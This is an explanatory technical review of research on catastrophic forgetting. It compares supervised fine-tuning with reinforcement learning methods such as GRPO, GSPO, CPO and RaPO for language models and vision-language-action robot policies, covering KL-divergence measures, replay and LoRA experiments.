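A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, including the user's question, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, samples one, and adds it to the text. An answer of 300 tokens is therefore an episode of 300 steps. Studies of forgetting mostly use questions with checkable answers, so a program can give a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

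The question is part of a language model's state, so two tasks with different questions share no states. The question also specifies what the model should do, so the tasks rarely conflict. As with Atari games, most forgetting must therefore come from the shared weights. The original task is harder to define, because it consists of everything the model could do before fine-tuning. Researchers can only sample it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

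In 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 with PPO to give answers people preferred. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on public benchmarks of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. OpenAI reduced it with a form of replay, mixing updates on GPT-3's pre-training text into the PPO training. This worked better than a stronger KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, though some losses remained.

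### Two ways to teach a new task

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given answer to each question. This is behavioural cloning on the new task, with a person or another model as the expert.

These studies usually use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method without a critic. It draws a group of answers to the same question from the current model. Each answer's score, called its advantage, is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

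In *RL's Razor*, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Stronger models wrote the worked answers used for supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and chemistry. The reinforcement-learning runs used GRPO with no KL penalty.

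A model trained gently forgets less but also learns less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, the old scores stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, they fell, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop in old scores. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, started from higher scores but still lost old skills when supervised fine-tuning taught them chemistry.

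The researchers found the same pattern in a simulated robot. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights that turns camera images and instructions into movements, to pick up a can. They trained one version by supervised learning on ten successful demonstrations by another robot policy for each of 100 can positions, and the other with REINFORCE, using five attempts per position in each round. Both methods improved the grasp, but reinforcement learning largely preserved the robot's ability to open and close drawers, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it. The experiment covered only one new task and one family of old ones, so it broadens the evidence without strengthening it much.

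### Predicting forgetting from the new task

The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. Training language models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so they used a small three-layer network, first trained on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, then measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different policies could score 100%, as is often true of tasks with written answers.

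They fitted a curve that predicts forgetting from each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, and an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Measure of change | R² in the digit task |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to fine-tuned policy | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the two policies | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
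| Change in the network's activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Plain sum of changes in weights | 0.34 |

The first three rows compare the policies' outputs only on the new task. In the language models, the same KL divergence gave an R² of 0.71, which is still high given that both quantities were only estimates.

An intervention provides stronger evidence than the correlation. For each digit, the researchers calculated the distribution over right answers closest to the original policy, and trained a supervised network on labels drawn from it. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Another supervised network, trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model, matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. In this task, then, the difference in forgetting between the methods came from the answers the networks were trained on.

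The paper also tested a popular rival explanation, that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of the weights. This apparent sparsity came from rounding, because the bfloat16 number format stores few digits and very small updates are lost. Repeating the training in a more precise format gave identical performance without the sparsity.

The paper doesn't explain why a larger change on the new task should disturb old skills. It also leaves out off-policy methods that collect their own data, such as SAC, so its finding doesn't settle why SAC and PPO ranked in opposite order in the parking and robot-arm studies.

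### On-policy data or wrong answers

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it also pushes wrong answers down. *RL's Razor* separates the two with four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
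| Answers from other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

SimPO trains a model to prefer given right answers over given wrong ones. The two methods in the top row showed similar trade-offs and changed the model less, as measured by KL divergence, while SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The results therefore depended largely on where the answers came from and little on whether the model learned from wrong ones.

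However, on-policy data can't be enough to prevent forgetting, because PPO is also on-policy and the parking policy trained with it quickly forgot perpendicular parking. A language model usually gives some right answers to the new questions from the start, so training can reach a good policy without changing the model much. The parking policy may have had to change its steering much more.

### A theorem and a three-answer example

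The paper supports the experiments with a theorem about a model that gives one answer from a finite set and receives a reward of 0 or 1. Among all the policies that are always right and that the model can represent, policy-gradient training converges to the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the original policy. The proof treats training as two alternating steps:

1. Discard the wrong answers from the current policy and rescale the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. The result is the always-right distribution closest to the current policy.
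2. Move the policy as close as possible to that distribution.

Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer, A, with probability 0.6 and two right answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Rescaling preserves the three-to-one ratio between B and C.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Closest always-right policy | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
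| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

All three trained policies earn full reward. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations whose answer is always C produces the policy in the last row, because its loss does not favour answers the model already gives.

The theorem assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family in which every answer keeps some probability, and that at least one of these policies always answers correctly. Taken literally, these conditions conflict, because a policy that gives wrong answers some probability will sometimes be wrong, so the result can only describe a limit. The theorem also requires the second step to be exact or its errors to add up to a finite total. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family.

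Even in an example with three answers, training only approximates the minimum-KL solution in the theorem, though it still favors solutions close to the original model. If the policy has a separate logit for each answer and training follows the gradient in small steps, the logit for B rises faster than the logit for C, the other correct answer, because the model gives B more often. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, it gives B with probability 95% and C with probability 4%. The KL divergence is then about 1.02, compared with a minimum of 0.86 at that accuracy and 2.23 for a model that learned only C.

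### Answers that go out of date

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also credit on-policy data with reducing forgetting. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average loss in performance on other tasks, including mathematics and two tests of safe behaviour. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

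| New task | Supervised: gain / loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little, so GRPO's scoring of each answer relative to its group can't be the main reason for the low forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

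How much a model forgets can depend on how recently its training answers were written. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on correct answers written by the original model, it still forgot a great deal. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned as much as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the model, this method takes less computation than reinforcement learning.

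The first of these results is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. The original model's right answers are samples from the always-right distribution closest to that model (the second row of the three-answer table), and training on that distribution caused the least forgetting in the digit task. One possible explanation is that a model trained twice on a limited set of sampled answers memorises them instead of matching the distribution they came from. Supervised training with a lower learning rate caused less forgetting but also less learning. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between forgetting and KL divergence from the original model did not always hold in their experiments.

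Their own explanation uses a different KL divergence, between the model and an ideal policy that has both the old and new skills. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning corresponds to the direction of this divergence that draws samples from the target, and reinforcement learning to the direction that draws them from the model. Supervised fine-tuning is usually expected to spread probability over everything in the target, while reinforcement learning is expected to concentrate on one part and may abandon the rest.

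A simulation with bell curves showed when that expectation fails. When the model was a single curve covering the old skill, learning the new one reduced the old overlap by 0.70 with the reinforcement-learning objective and by 0.64 with the supervised one. When the model had a second, spare curve, the supervised objective reduced the overlap by 0.12, while the reinforcement-learning objective moved the spare curve and left the old one largely intact. The advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore depend on whether the model can handle the new task separately, as the small networks with spare hidden units did.

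### Updates that never happen

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, on seven sets of image questions, one after another. By the end, supervised fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on science questions from 95.2% to 76.1%, while GRPO had lowered it from 95.6% to 93.0%. Forgetting across all seven tasks averaged 10.4 points for supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 for GRPO.

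GRPO also learned much less than supervised fine-tuning on some tasks, finishing at 41% on pathology images compared with 62%. Its learning rate was ten times lower, so the comparison is less controlled than the one in *RL's Razor*, which tested a range of rates for both methods. However, supervised training on all seven tasks at once still cut the score on a hard general benchmark from 47.5% to 33.2%, a loss that the order of the tasks can't explain.

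Lai and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning disturbs old knowledge because it pushes the model towards the given answer even when the question is far beyond the model's ability. GRPO, by contrast, makes no update when every answer in a group earns the same reward. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, for example, each reward equals the group average, so each answer's advantage is zero.

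Their main evidence is that the model's accuracy rose and then fell when it was trained only on questions it had never got right. This is evidence about learning, and they didn't directly measure how updates for one task interfere with another. They also tested removing questions the model couldn't answer before training. This filter kept between 37% and 81% of each dataset, and forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Filtering saves computation, but the result doesn't suggest that the removed questions contributed to forgetting.

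This explanation is closer to the on-policy one than the dispute suggests. A model that never writes a certain correct answer can't be rewarded for it, so on-policy training doesn't push the model toward that answer. Under either explanation, supervised fine-tuning does harm when it trains the model to give answers that it would otherwise hardly ever give.

Lai and colleagues agree that the KL penalty is not the main protection, since average final accuracy on the seven trained tasks was 59.5% without it and 60.0% with it. But the penalty did provide some protection. Without it, training became so unstable on the later tasks that they had to restart it several times. The model's score on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in a picture also fell from 86.6% to 74.2% when it wrote out its reasoning.

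### Five newer tasks

In July 2026, a reply by Luo, Wang and colleagues, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, challenged the idea that reinforcement learning resists forgetting by nature. They point out that the datasets in the study by Lai and colleagues were two to seven years older than the model. The model may therefore have seen similar material in pre-training, which would make those skills easier to retain. Luo, Wang and colleagues chose five tasks released between May and October 2025, on which the model initially scored low: medical images, finding a path through a grid, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts.

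They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on these tasks in order. Their strongest baseline was GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits changes in the probability of a whole answer instead of each token. These are the average accuracies for the model with 4 billion weights:

| Method | Just after each task | At the end | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77% | 40.30% | 64% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.34% | 48.46% | 82% |
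| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67% | 52.15% | 89% |
| GSPO | 70.07% | 55.93% | 80% |
| CPO, the paper's method | 69.73% | 67.32% | 97% |

The averages include the last task, which the model had no time to forget. On the first four tasks, accuracy with GSPO fell by an average of 17.7 points. Path-finding accounts for 60% of that loss, as its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 43.2%. With GRPO, path-finding accuracy ended at 15.3%, below the model's 20.8% before any training.

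Average scores on a set of general image benchmarks also fell, from 59.5% before fine-tuning to 50.9% after GSPO and 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning. These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting, but they agree with the earlier studies that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the supervised models learned only answers while the GSPO models wrote out their reasoning.

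### Measuring KL on the old task

Luo and colleagues argue that the KL divergence that matters is the one on the old task. Their bound makes this precise. Let π̃ be the policy at the end of the old task and π the policy after further training. Then

|old-task return of π̃ − old-task return of π| ≤ B × √(H · D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the mean KL divergence per token from π̃ to π. The average runs over questions from the old task and over text that the old policy would write.

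The proof has three parts. A difference in expected reward can't exceed B times the total variation between the two distributions over answers. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to the square root of half their KL divergence. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, which is H × D.

With a reward range of 1, answers of 1,000 tokens and a mean divergence of 0.0001 per token, the limit is √(1,000 × 0.0001 / 2) = √0.05, or about 0.22, so accuracy on the old task can fall by at most 22 percentage points. At a mean divergence of 0.002, the limit reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. Although a small divergence guarantees a small loss, a large one may be harmless if the model has only changed its wording.

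KL on the new task carries no such guarantee, and Luo and colleagues say it can stand in for the old-task measure only when the two tasks are close. It fails in the apple game with c = 0.5. Plain fine-tuning and EWC ended up behaving identically on the way to the apple, so their KL divergence from the original policy on the new task was the same, about 2.15. On the walk home, the KL divergence was 0.44 for plain fine-tuning, which ruined the skill, and zero for EWC, which preserved it.

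This is compatible with the finding in *RL's Razor*, because EWC deliberately protects the old task and the runs in that paper had no such protection. When training runs start from the same model and learn the same task, a larger change in behaviour may well affect other tasks more. The finding is better read as a regularity among such runs than as a law about any two policies. The paper never tested whether KL on old tasks would predict forgetting better, because a language model has too many old tasks to sample fully.

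### What the KL penalty did

*RL's Razor* set the KL penalty to zero and used KL divergence only to measure how far each model had moved. Luo and colleagues partly misread it as attributing low forgetting to the KL penalty in methods such as GRPO. Showing that the penalty works badly therefore doesn't refute the paper's finding. A direct test would check whether KL on the new task predicts forgetting across the five newer tasks, but Luo and colleagues don't report one.

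The evidence against the penalty is also mixed. In the 4-billion-weight model, the penalty reduced the drop from 10.9 points to 6.5 and raised final accuracy by 3.7 points, though it lowered initial learning by 0.7 points. In the 2-billion-weight model, it reduced the drop from 11.6 points to 6.5 but lowered final accuracy by 2 points, because the model had learned much less. On path-finding, the smaller model reached only 26% with the penalty, compared with 55% without it. The penalty reduced forgetting in both models, partly because they had learned less to begin with. The tables don't include the spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

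### How CPO protects weights

Continual Policy Optimization, or CPO, tries to keep KL on old tasks low without storing old data. Its derivation leads to the same kind of penalty as EWC's. Calculating the Fisher information takes extra passes through a large model, so CPO uses a cheaper signal, how far each weight moved while the model learned the old task:

1. Train on the first task with GSPO.
2. In each block of weights, find the 2.5% that moved furthest and add them to a protected set. The smallest model uses 10%.
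3. On the next task, add a penalty proportional to the average absolute change in the protected weights.
4. Repeat, keeping all earlier weights in the set.

CPO's final accuracy of 67.32% is 11 points above GSPO's, and it initially learned tasks almost as well. It retained 74% accuracy on path-finding, and its KL divergence on old tasks was much lower than GSPO's. CPO helped less in the 2-billion-parameter model, with average accuracy falling from 65.34% to 53.82%.

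Luo and colleagues then changed one part of CPO at a time:

| Version | Just after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO alone | 70.07% | 55.93% |
| Randomly chosen weights, absolute penalty | 69.22% | 56.15% |
| Weights that moved furthest, squared penalty | 69.68% | 57.36% |
| Weights that moved furthest, absolute penalty | 69.73% | 67.32% |

The form of the penalty matters, as does the choice of which weights to protect. A squared penalty hardly resists small changes because its slope shrinks to zero as the change does, so thousands of weights can each drift a little. An absolute penalty has the same slope for small and large changes, which keeps most of the protected weights almost fixed.

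CPO works better than its derivation would predict. The derivation leads to a squared penalty, which barely helped. It also links how far a weight moves during training to its Fisher information, but only under plain gradient descent and if another factor doesn't vary too much between important weights. The experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose rescaled steps weaken that link. CPO may work for the simpler reason that, much like PackNet, it nearly freezes the weights each task changed most.

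### Choosing among right answers

KL on the new task has a more useful role in an earlier study, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (May 2026). Lou, Guo and colleagues taught Qwen2-VL-2B to name 200 kinds of object in artistic images, 20 kinds at a time, from five examples of each. GRPO finished at 74.7% with 20.0 points of forgetting, and supervised fine-tuning finished at 64.5% with 39.8 points.

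The researchers looked at groups in which every answer earned full reward. GRPO treats these answers as equally good, but some had drifted much further than others from the policy at the end of the previous task, as measured by the average log-ratio of the two policies' token probabilities. The model forgot less when the researchers gave no reward to correct answers that had drifted more than the group's average, and forgot more when they rewarded only those answers.

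This is an experimental manipulation, so it supports the claim in *RL's Razor* more directly than a correlation can. It also meets the condition that Luo and colleagues set, because the model is asked the same question about the same sort of picture at each stage.

The full method, RaPO, adds a bonus of 0.5 × e^(−20 × drift) to each answer's reward. The bonus is 0.41 at a drift of 0.01 and 0.07 at a drift of 0.1. A right answer's reward is otherwise 1 higher than that of a wrong answer in the same format, so the bonus can't lift the wrong answer above the right one. It mainly affects the ranking of answers that are equally right. RaPO also replaces each group's standard deviation with a running average that carries over between tasks, which keeps update sizes from jumping when a new task begins.

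| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.7% | 20.0 points |
| With the running average | 79.4% | 13.2 points |
| With the drift bonus | 82.6% | 8.4 points |
| RaPO, with both | 85.9% | 4.7 points |

By comparison, removing the KL penalty from GRPO raised forgetting only from 20.0 to 22.9 points, well within the variation between runs. The penalty restrains the model regardless of an answer's reward, while the bonus changes which correct answers training makes more likely. On a harder set of images, chosen to mislead classifiers and split into 20 tasks, forgetting was still 35 points with RaPO, compared with 48 with GRPO.

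Forgetting almost disappeared when Lou and colleagues trained the model on a fixed list of objects, so that the correct labels stayed the same, and changed the style of the images, for example from photographs to drawings. Across six styles, forgetting was 0.3 points with GRPO and 1.3 with supervised fine-tuning. When each task instead brings new names, every correct answer in the latest round of training is one of those names, and the model may learn to prefer them even for old objects. The researchers attribute the greater forgetting with new names to this kind of confusion between tasks. Du and colleagues found a matching pattern in robots, which forgot most when similar inputs required different responses.

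## Robot policies built on vision-language models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers make one by taking a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on recordings of robots. OpenVLA, the 7-billion-weight policy in the robot experiment of *RL's Razor*, produces each movement as a string of tokens, as a language model produces words. A variant, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts several movements at once. Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with about 3 billion weights each, start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements.

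The small networks in *Continual World* started from random weights and retained about 6% of their skill under plain fine-tuning. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have retained nearly all of their skill in some experiments and very little in others. Much of this variation comes from whether the robot learned by reinforcement or by imitation, and some probably comes from the choice of tasks.

### Five tasks in a row

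In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT on three suites of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects. In the Spatial suite, the arm picks up a black bowl from a different place in each of five successive tasks, such as beside a ramekin or in a drawer, and always puts it on a plate. In the Object suite, it puts five different groceries in a basket. The third suite has longer tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing the drawer.

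The policy learned five tasks from a suite one after another, using GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. It trained on each task for 5,120 or 10,240 attempts and never returned to earlier tasks. Another five tasks per suite were used only for testing. The table averages results over the three suites, with three runs per suite.

| Method | Success on trained tasks at the end | Forgetting, in points | Success on untrained tasks |
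|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65% | – | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88% | −0.4 | 56% |
| EWC | 78% | 0.5 | 55% |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 86% | 1.6 | 53% |
| Replay of the policy's own old outputs | 83% | 2.1 | 55% |
| Separate added weights for each task | 87% | 0 | 52% |
| Slower learning in the pre-trained layers | 80% | −1.2 | 55% |
| Keeping half of each task's weight change | 76% | 1.8 | 54% |
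| All five tasks together | 91% | – | 55% |

Plain fine-tuning caused no forgetting on average, so the retention methods had almost none to prevent. EWC and the last two sequential methods mainly limited new learning. On the Spatial suite, for example, the success rate rose from 57% to 81% with plain fine-tuning but only to 66% with EWC. Training on all the tasks together worked slightly better than plain fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues closed the gap in the suites where it was largest by doubling the training on the weakest task.

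Forgetting also stayed below 2 points when the Spatial tasks were reordered in three ways, and when each task had its own camera position, lighting or robot position. A sequence of 30 tasks from all three suites also caused little forgetting.

Before reinforcement learning, however, Hu and colleagues trained the policy on a few demonstrations so that it would sometimes succeed at these tasks and earn rewards. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that this preparation covered the complete suite. Reinforcement learning therefore refined skills the policy already partly had, which probably requires smaller changes than learning a task from scratch. The "untrained" tasks may not have been entirely new to the policy either.

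### Counting the weights in LoRA

Hu and colleagues trained the policy with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A layer with weight matrix W₀ then uses W₀ + BA, where B is a tall matrix with r columns and A is a wide matrix with r rows. The number r is called the rank.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 32, B and A each have 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 weights, so LoRA trains 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many as in the full matrix. For the whole 7-billion-weight policy, it trains about 100 million.

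LoRA's correction uses a matrix A to reduce the layer's 4,096 input values to 32 numbers, then expands these to 4,096 output values. If A maps an input to zero, the layer's output for that input is the same as before fine-tuning. A does not map most real inputs exactly to zero, so LoRA limits interference but does not rule it out.

The restriction seems to hinder reinforcement learning very little. Hu and colleagues argue that an attempt scored only as a success or failure carries very little information, so 100 million adjustable weights are more than enough for about 50,000 attempts. A demonstration carries far more information because it specifies every movement.

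### Removing one ingredient at a time

Hu and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to the combination of a large pre-trained model, LoRA and on-policy learning. They tested this on the Spatial suite by removing each of the three in turn. The third column below is calculated from their figures by adding the forgetting on the first four tasks back to the final average.

| Version | Success before training | Just after each task | At the end | Forgetting, in points | Untrained tasks |
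|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 57% | 81% | 81% | 0.3 | 57% |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% | 30% | 78.7 | 1% |
| No LoRA | 57% | 40% | 7% | 40.9 | 0% |
| Small network of 12 million weights | 67% | 22% | 13% | 11.4 | 0% |

In the clearest result, the policy trained by imitation learned each task better than with reinforcement learning, then forgot nearly all of it. This fits the explanation from work on language models that on-policy training changes behaviour less. But Hu and colleagues report only one imitation setting, whereas *RL's Razor* reports a range. With a gentler setting, the policy might have forgotten less while still learning enough.

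Without LoRA, the policy performed worse on a task just after training on it than it had before any reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training itself failed, possibly because the learning rate was too high. Hu and colleagues changed no other settings when they removed LoRA, but training all the weights usually requires a lower learning rate than training with LoRA.

The low rank doesn't seem to be what protects the policy. When Hu and colleagues raised the rank from 32 to 512, forgetting was still only 0.6 points, even though the weight changes had about the same average rank as in full fine-tuning. But the changes in full fine-tuning were about ten times larger by a standard measure. They were also spread much less evenly across the layers, which Hu and colleagues consider the likely cause of the damage. Full fine-tuning with smaller steps would test whether size alone explains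 the damage.

The small network's forgetting figure of 11.4 is misleadingly low because the measure excludes losses from before the network started a new task. By then, its success on that task had already fallen by an average of 63 points from the original level, a loss of most of its skill. The network also differed from the VLA in design, size and pre-training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

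Hu and colleagues attribute the advantage of large models to the fact that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal, which also limited forgetting in the linear models. But this should have protected the small network too, because the typical inner product of two random unit vectors is about 1/√d, or only 0.0003 for 12 million weights. Forgetting depends on how much the tasks' gradients actually overlap, and gradients from related tasks aren't random.

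They therefore also measured how strongly the new task's gradient falls on weights that matter for the old tasks, using the Fisher information from EWC. The score was 0.02 for the VLA and 0.16 for the small network. This supports their account only loosely, because they divided each network's Fisher values by its own largest value. A single weight with an extreme Fisher value would lower the VLA's score.

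### Imitation with a little replay

The best evidence on pre-training comes from imitation learning. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, taught policies ten LIBERO tasks in sequence from demonstrations. They stored some samples from each old task and drew half of every training batch from them. The table gives the average drop in performance on old tasks, in percentage points, over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. The average covers all the later stages of training, not only the last.

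| Stored samples per old task | Pi0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small transformer, 15 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.2% of the data) | 58 | 75 | 71 |
| 100 (2%) | 12 | 18 | 46 |
| 1,000 (20%) | 0 | 2 | 26 |

The pre-trained policies used a small replay store far better than the small transformer did, but they still needed one. Without replay, they lost between 56 and 76 points on the two suites tested, and EWC barely helped. *RECALL* (2026) also found severe forgetting when a VLA trained only on new demonstrations, and much better retention when old data were mixed in. Resistance to forgetting is therefore not a general property of VLAs, since in the imitation studies it depends on replay.

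Liu, Kim and colleagues also trained Pi0's architecture from random weights. With 1,000 stored samples per task, this version showed no forgetting either, but its average success on newly learned tasks was only 66%, compared with 86% for the fully pre-trained version. A version pre-trained on images and text but no robot data reached 90%, so pre-training on robot data wasn't necessary for good retention with that much replay. Pre-training affected forgetting more when fewer samples were stored.

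Model size also affected forgetting. Among versions trained from random weights, average forgetting was 11 points in the smallest and zero or slightly negative in the largest. Wołczyk and colleagues had found no clear effect of size in their robot task, but their networks were all much smaller and were trained without replay in that test.

### Relearning a lost task

With only ten stored samples, Pi0 forgot most of what it had learned, but it recovered quickly. Liu, Kim and colleagues took the vision-language part of the network after training on the next task and retrained the policy on the previous one. The policy regained its earlier peak in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, compared with 33% to 187% for the small transformer.

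General practice could explain some of this, as it did in the early experiments with sums. But Pi0 had also practised earlier tasks before its first attempt at most tasks, and that attempt took at least ten times as long. The network had therefore probably kept something specific to the lost task.

When parts of the network from before and after training on a new task were combined, using the newer vision-language part harmed performance on the old task more than using the newer action part. Much of the forgetting may therefore come from a change in how the vision-language part represents the scene, which the action part can no longer process correctly to produce movements.

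### Folding towels and pressing buttons

The LIBERO tasks are fairly similar to one another. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used more varied tasks on a pair of real robot arms. One sequence used a single arm to stack bowls, hang up a cup, press a button, fold a towel and push a box. The other used both arms for tasks such as folding a T-shirt and packing a bag. They trained Pi0.5, a successor to Pi0, by imitation and scored it with partial credit for completed steps.

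| Training | Final score, one arm | Backward transfer | Final score, two arms | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| With replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that VLAs forget more on real-world data than simulations had suggested. The real-world runs had no replay, so the fairer comparison is with simulated runs that also had none, which lost up to 76 points. Although the measures differ, the real-world and simulated losses look broadly similar.

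A very small replay store was enough to limit forgetting. Under the rules for dividing up space, the smallest store held only one recorded demonstration of each old single-arm task, and the policy forgot about 9 points. Forgetting also depended on how often the policy trained on the store. The policy lost 21 points when 5% of training batches came from old tasks. When 50% did, it lost nothing but learned new tasks less well.

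The hardest sequence had ten tasks, alternating between one-armed and two-armed. With the replay rate that had worked before, two-armed skills deteriorated severely whenever the policy moved on to a one-armed task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that one-armed practice trains the policy to keep the other arm still, which is wrong for two-armed tasks. Raising the replay share from 20% to 30% and drawing two-armed examples twice as often as one-armed ones reduced average forgetting to 2.7 points.

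### When the units change

A robot policy can lose a skill even if its weights stay the same. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually output numbers from about −1 to 1, which a separate formula converts into physical movements. The formula takes its range from the training data, typically the 1st to the 99th percentile of each kind of movement, so switching to a new task's range can change the movement that the same output produces.

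Suppose a joint's range in the first task is −0.1 to 0.1 radians, so an output of 0.5 turns the joint 0.05 radians. If a later task widens the range to −0.2 to 0.2, the same output turns it 0.1 radians, twice as far as the policy learned to turn it.

*FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting the range on the same two-armed platform, all with replay. The scores are averages over four sequences, two orders of the one-armed tasks and two orders of the two-armed tasks.

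| Source of the range | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own data | 62.0 | −6.3 |
| First task's data, then fixed | 77.0 | +0.4 |
| Own data in training, first task's in testing | 25.9 | −1.4 |
| Recalculated at every stage | 59.0 | −22.7 |
| Eight general recordings made beforehand, then fixed | 95.3 | +0.1 |

Recalculating the range caused substantial forgetting despite replay. Keeping the range fixed after the first task prevented this but made the results depend on which task came first. The one-armed sequence scored 97.2 when it began with stacking bowls and 45.7 when it began with pressing a button. Pressing a button involves a narrow range of movement, so many later movements fell far outside the fixed range and the policy learned them poorly. Backward transfer was still about zero because the policy kept the little it had learned.

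The earlier study by Zhu and colleagues obtained its strong replay results using the first task's range and the favourable order. The general recordings contain no benchmark tasks and cover the kinds of movement the robot is likely to need. With these recordings, the scores for the two one-armed orders were 98.4 and 94.4.

### How alike the benchmark tasks are

Each LIBERO suite varies different things between tasks, which makes it possible to check whether similar tasks are easier to retain. These are the imitation results of Liu, Kim and colleagues with 100 stored samples per task:

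| Suite | What changes between tasks | Pi0, points lost | GR00T N1.5, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The object | 4 | 12 |
| Spatial | Where the bowl starts | 16 | 15 |
| Goal | The action, object and destination, in one scene | 15 | 28 |
| LIBERO-10 | All of these and the scene | 23 | 53 |

Both policies forgot the most on LIBERO-10, the most varied suite. Pi0 had also learned that suite less well to begin with, so its proportional loss there was larger than it appears in the table. With 1,000 stored samples, most of the differences between suites disappeared. Shared scenes and movements therefore seem to make retention easier when replay is scarce.

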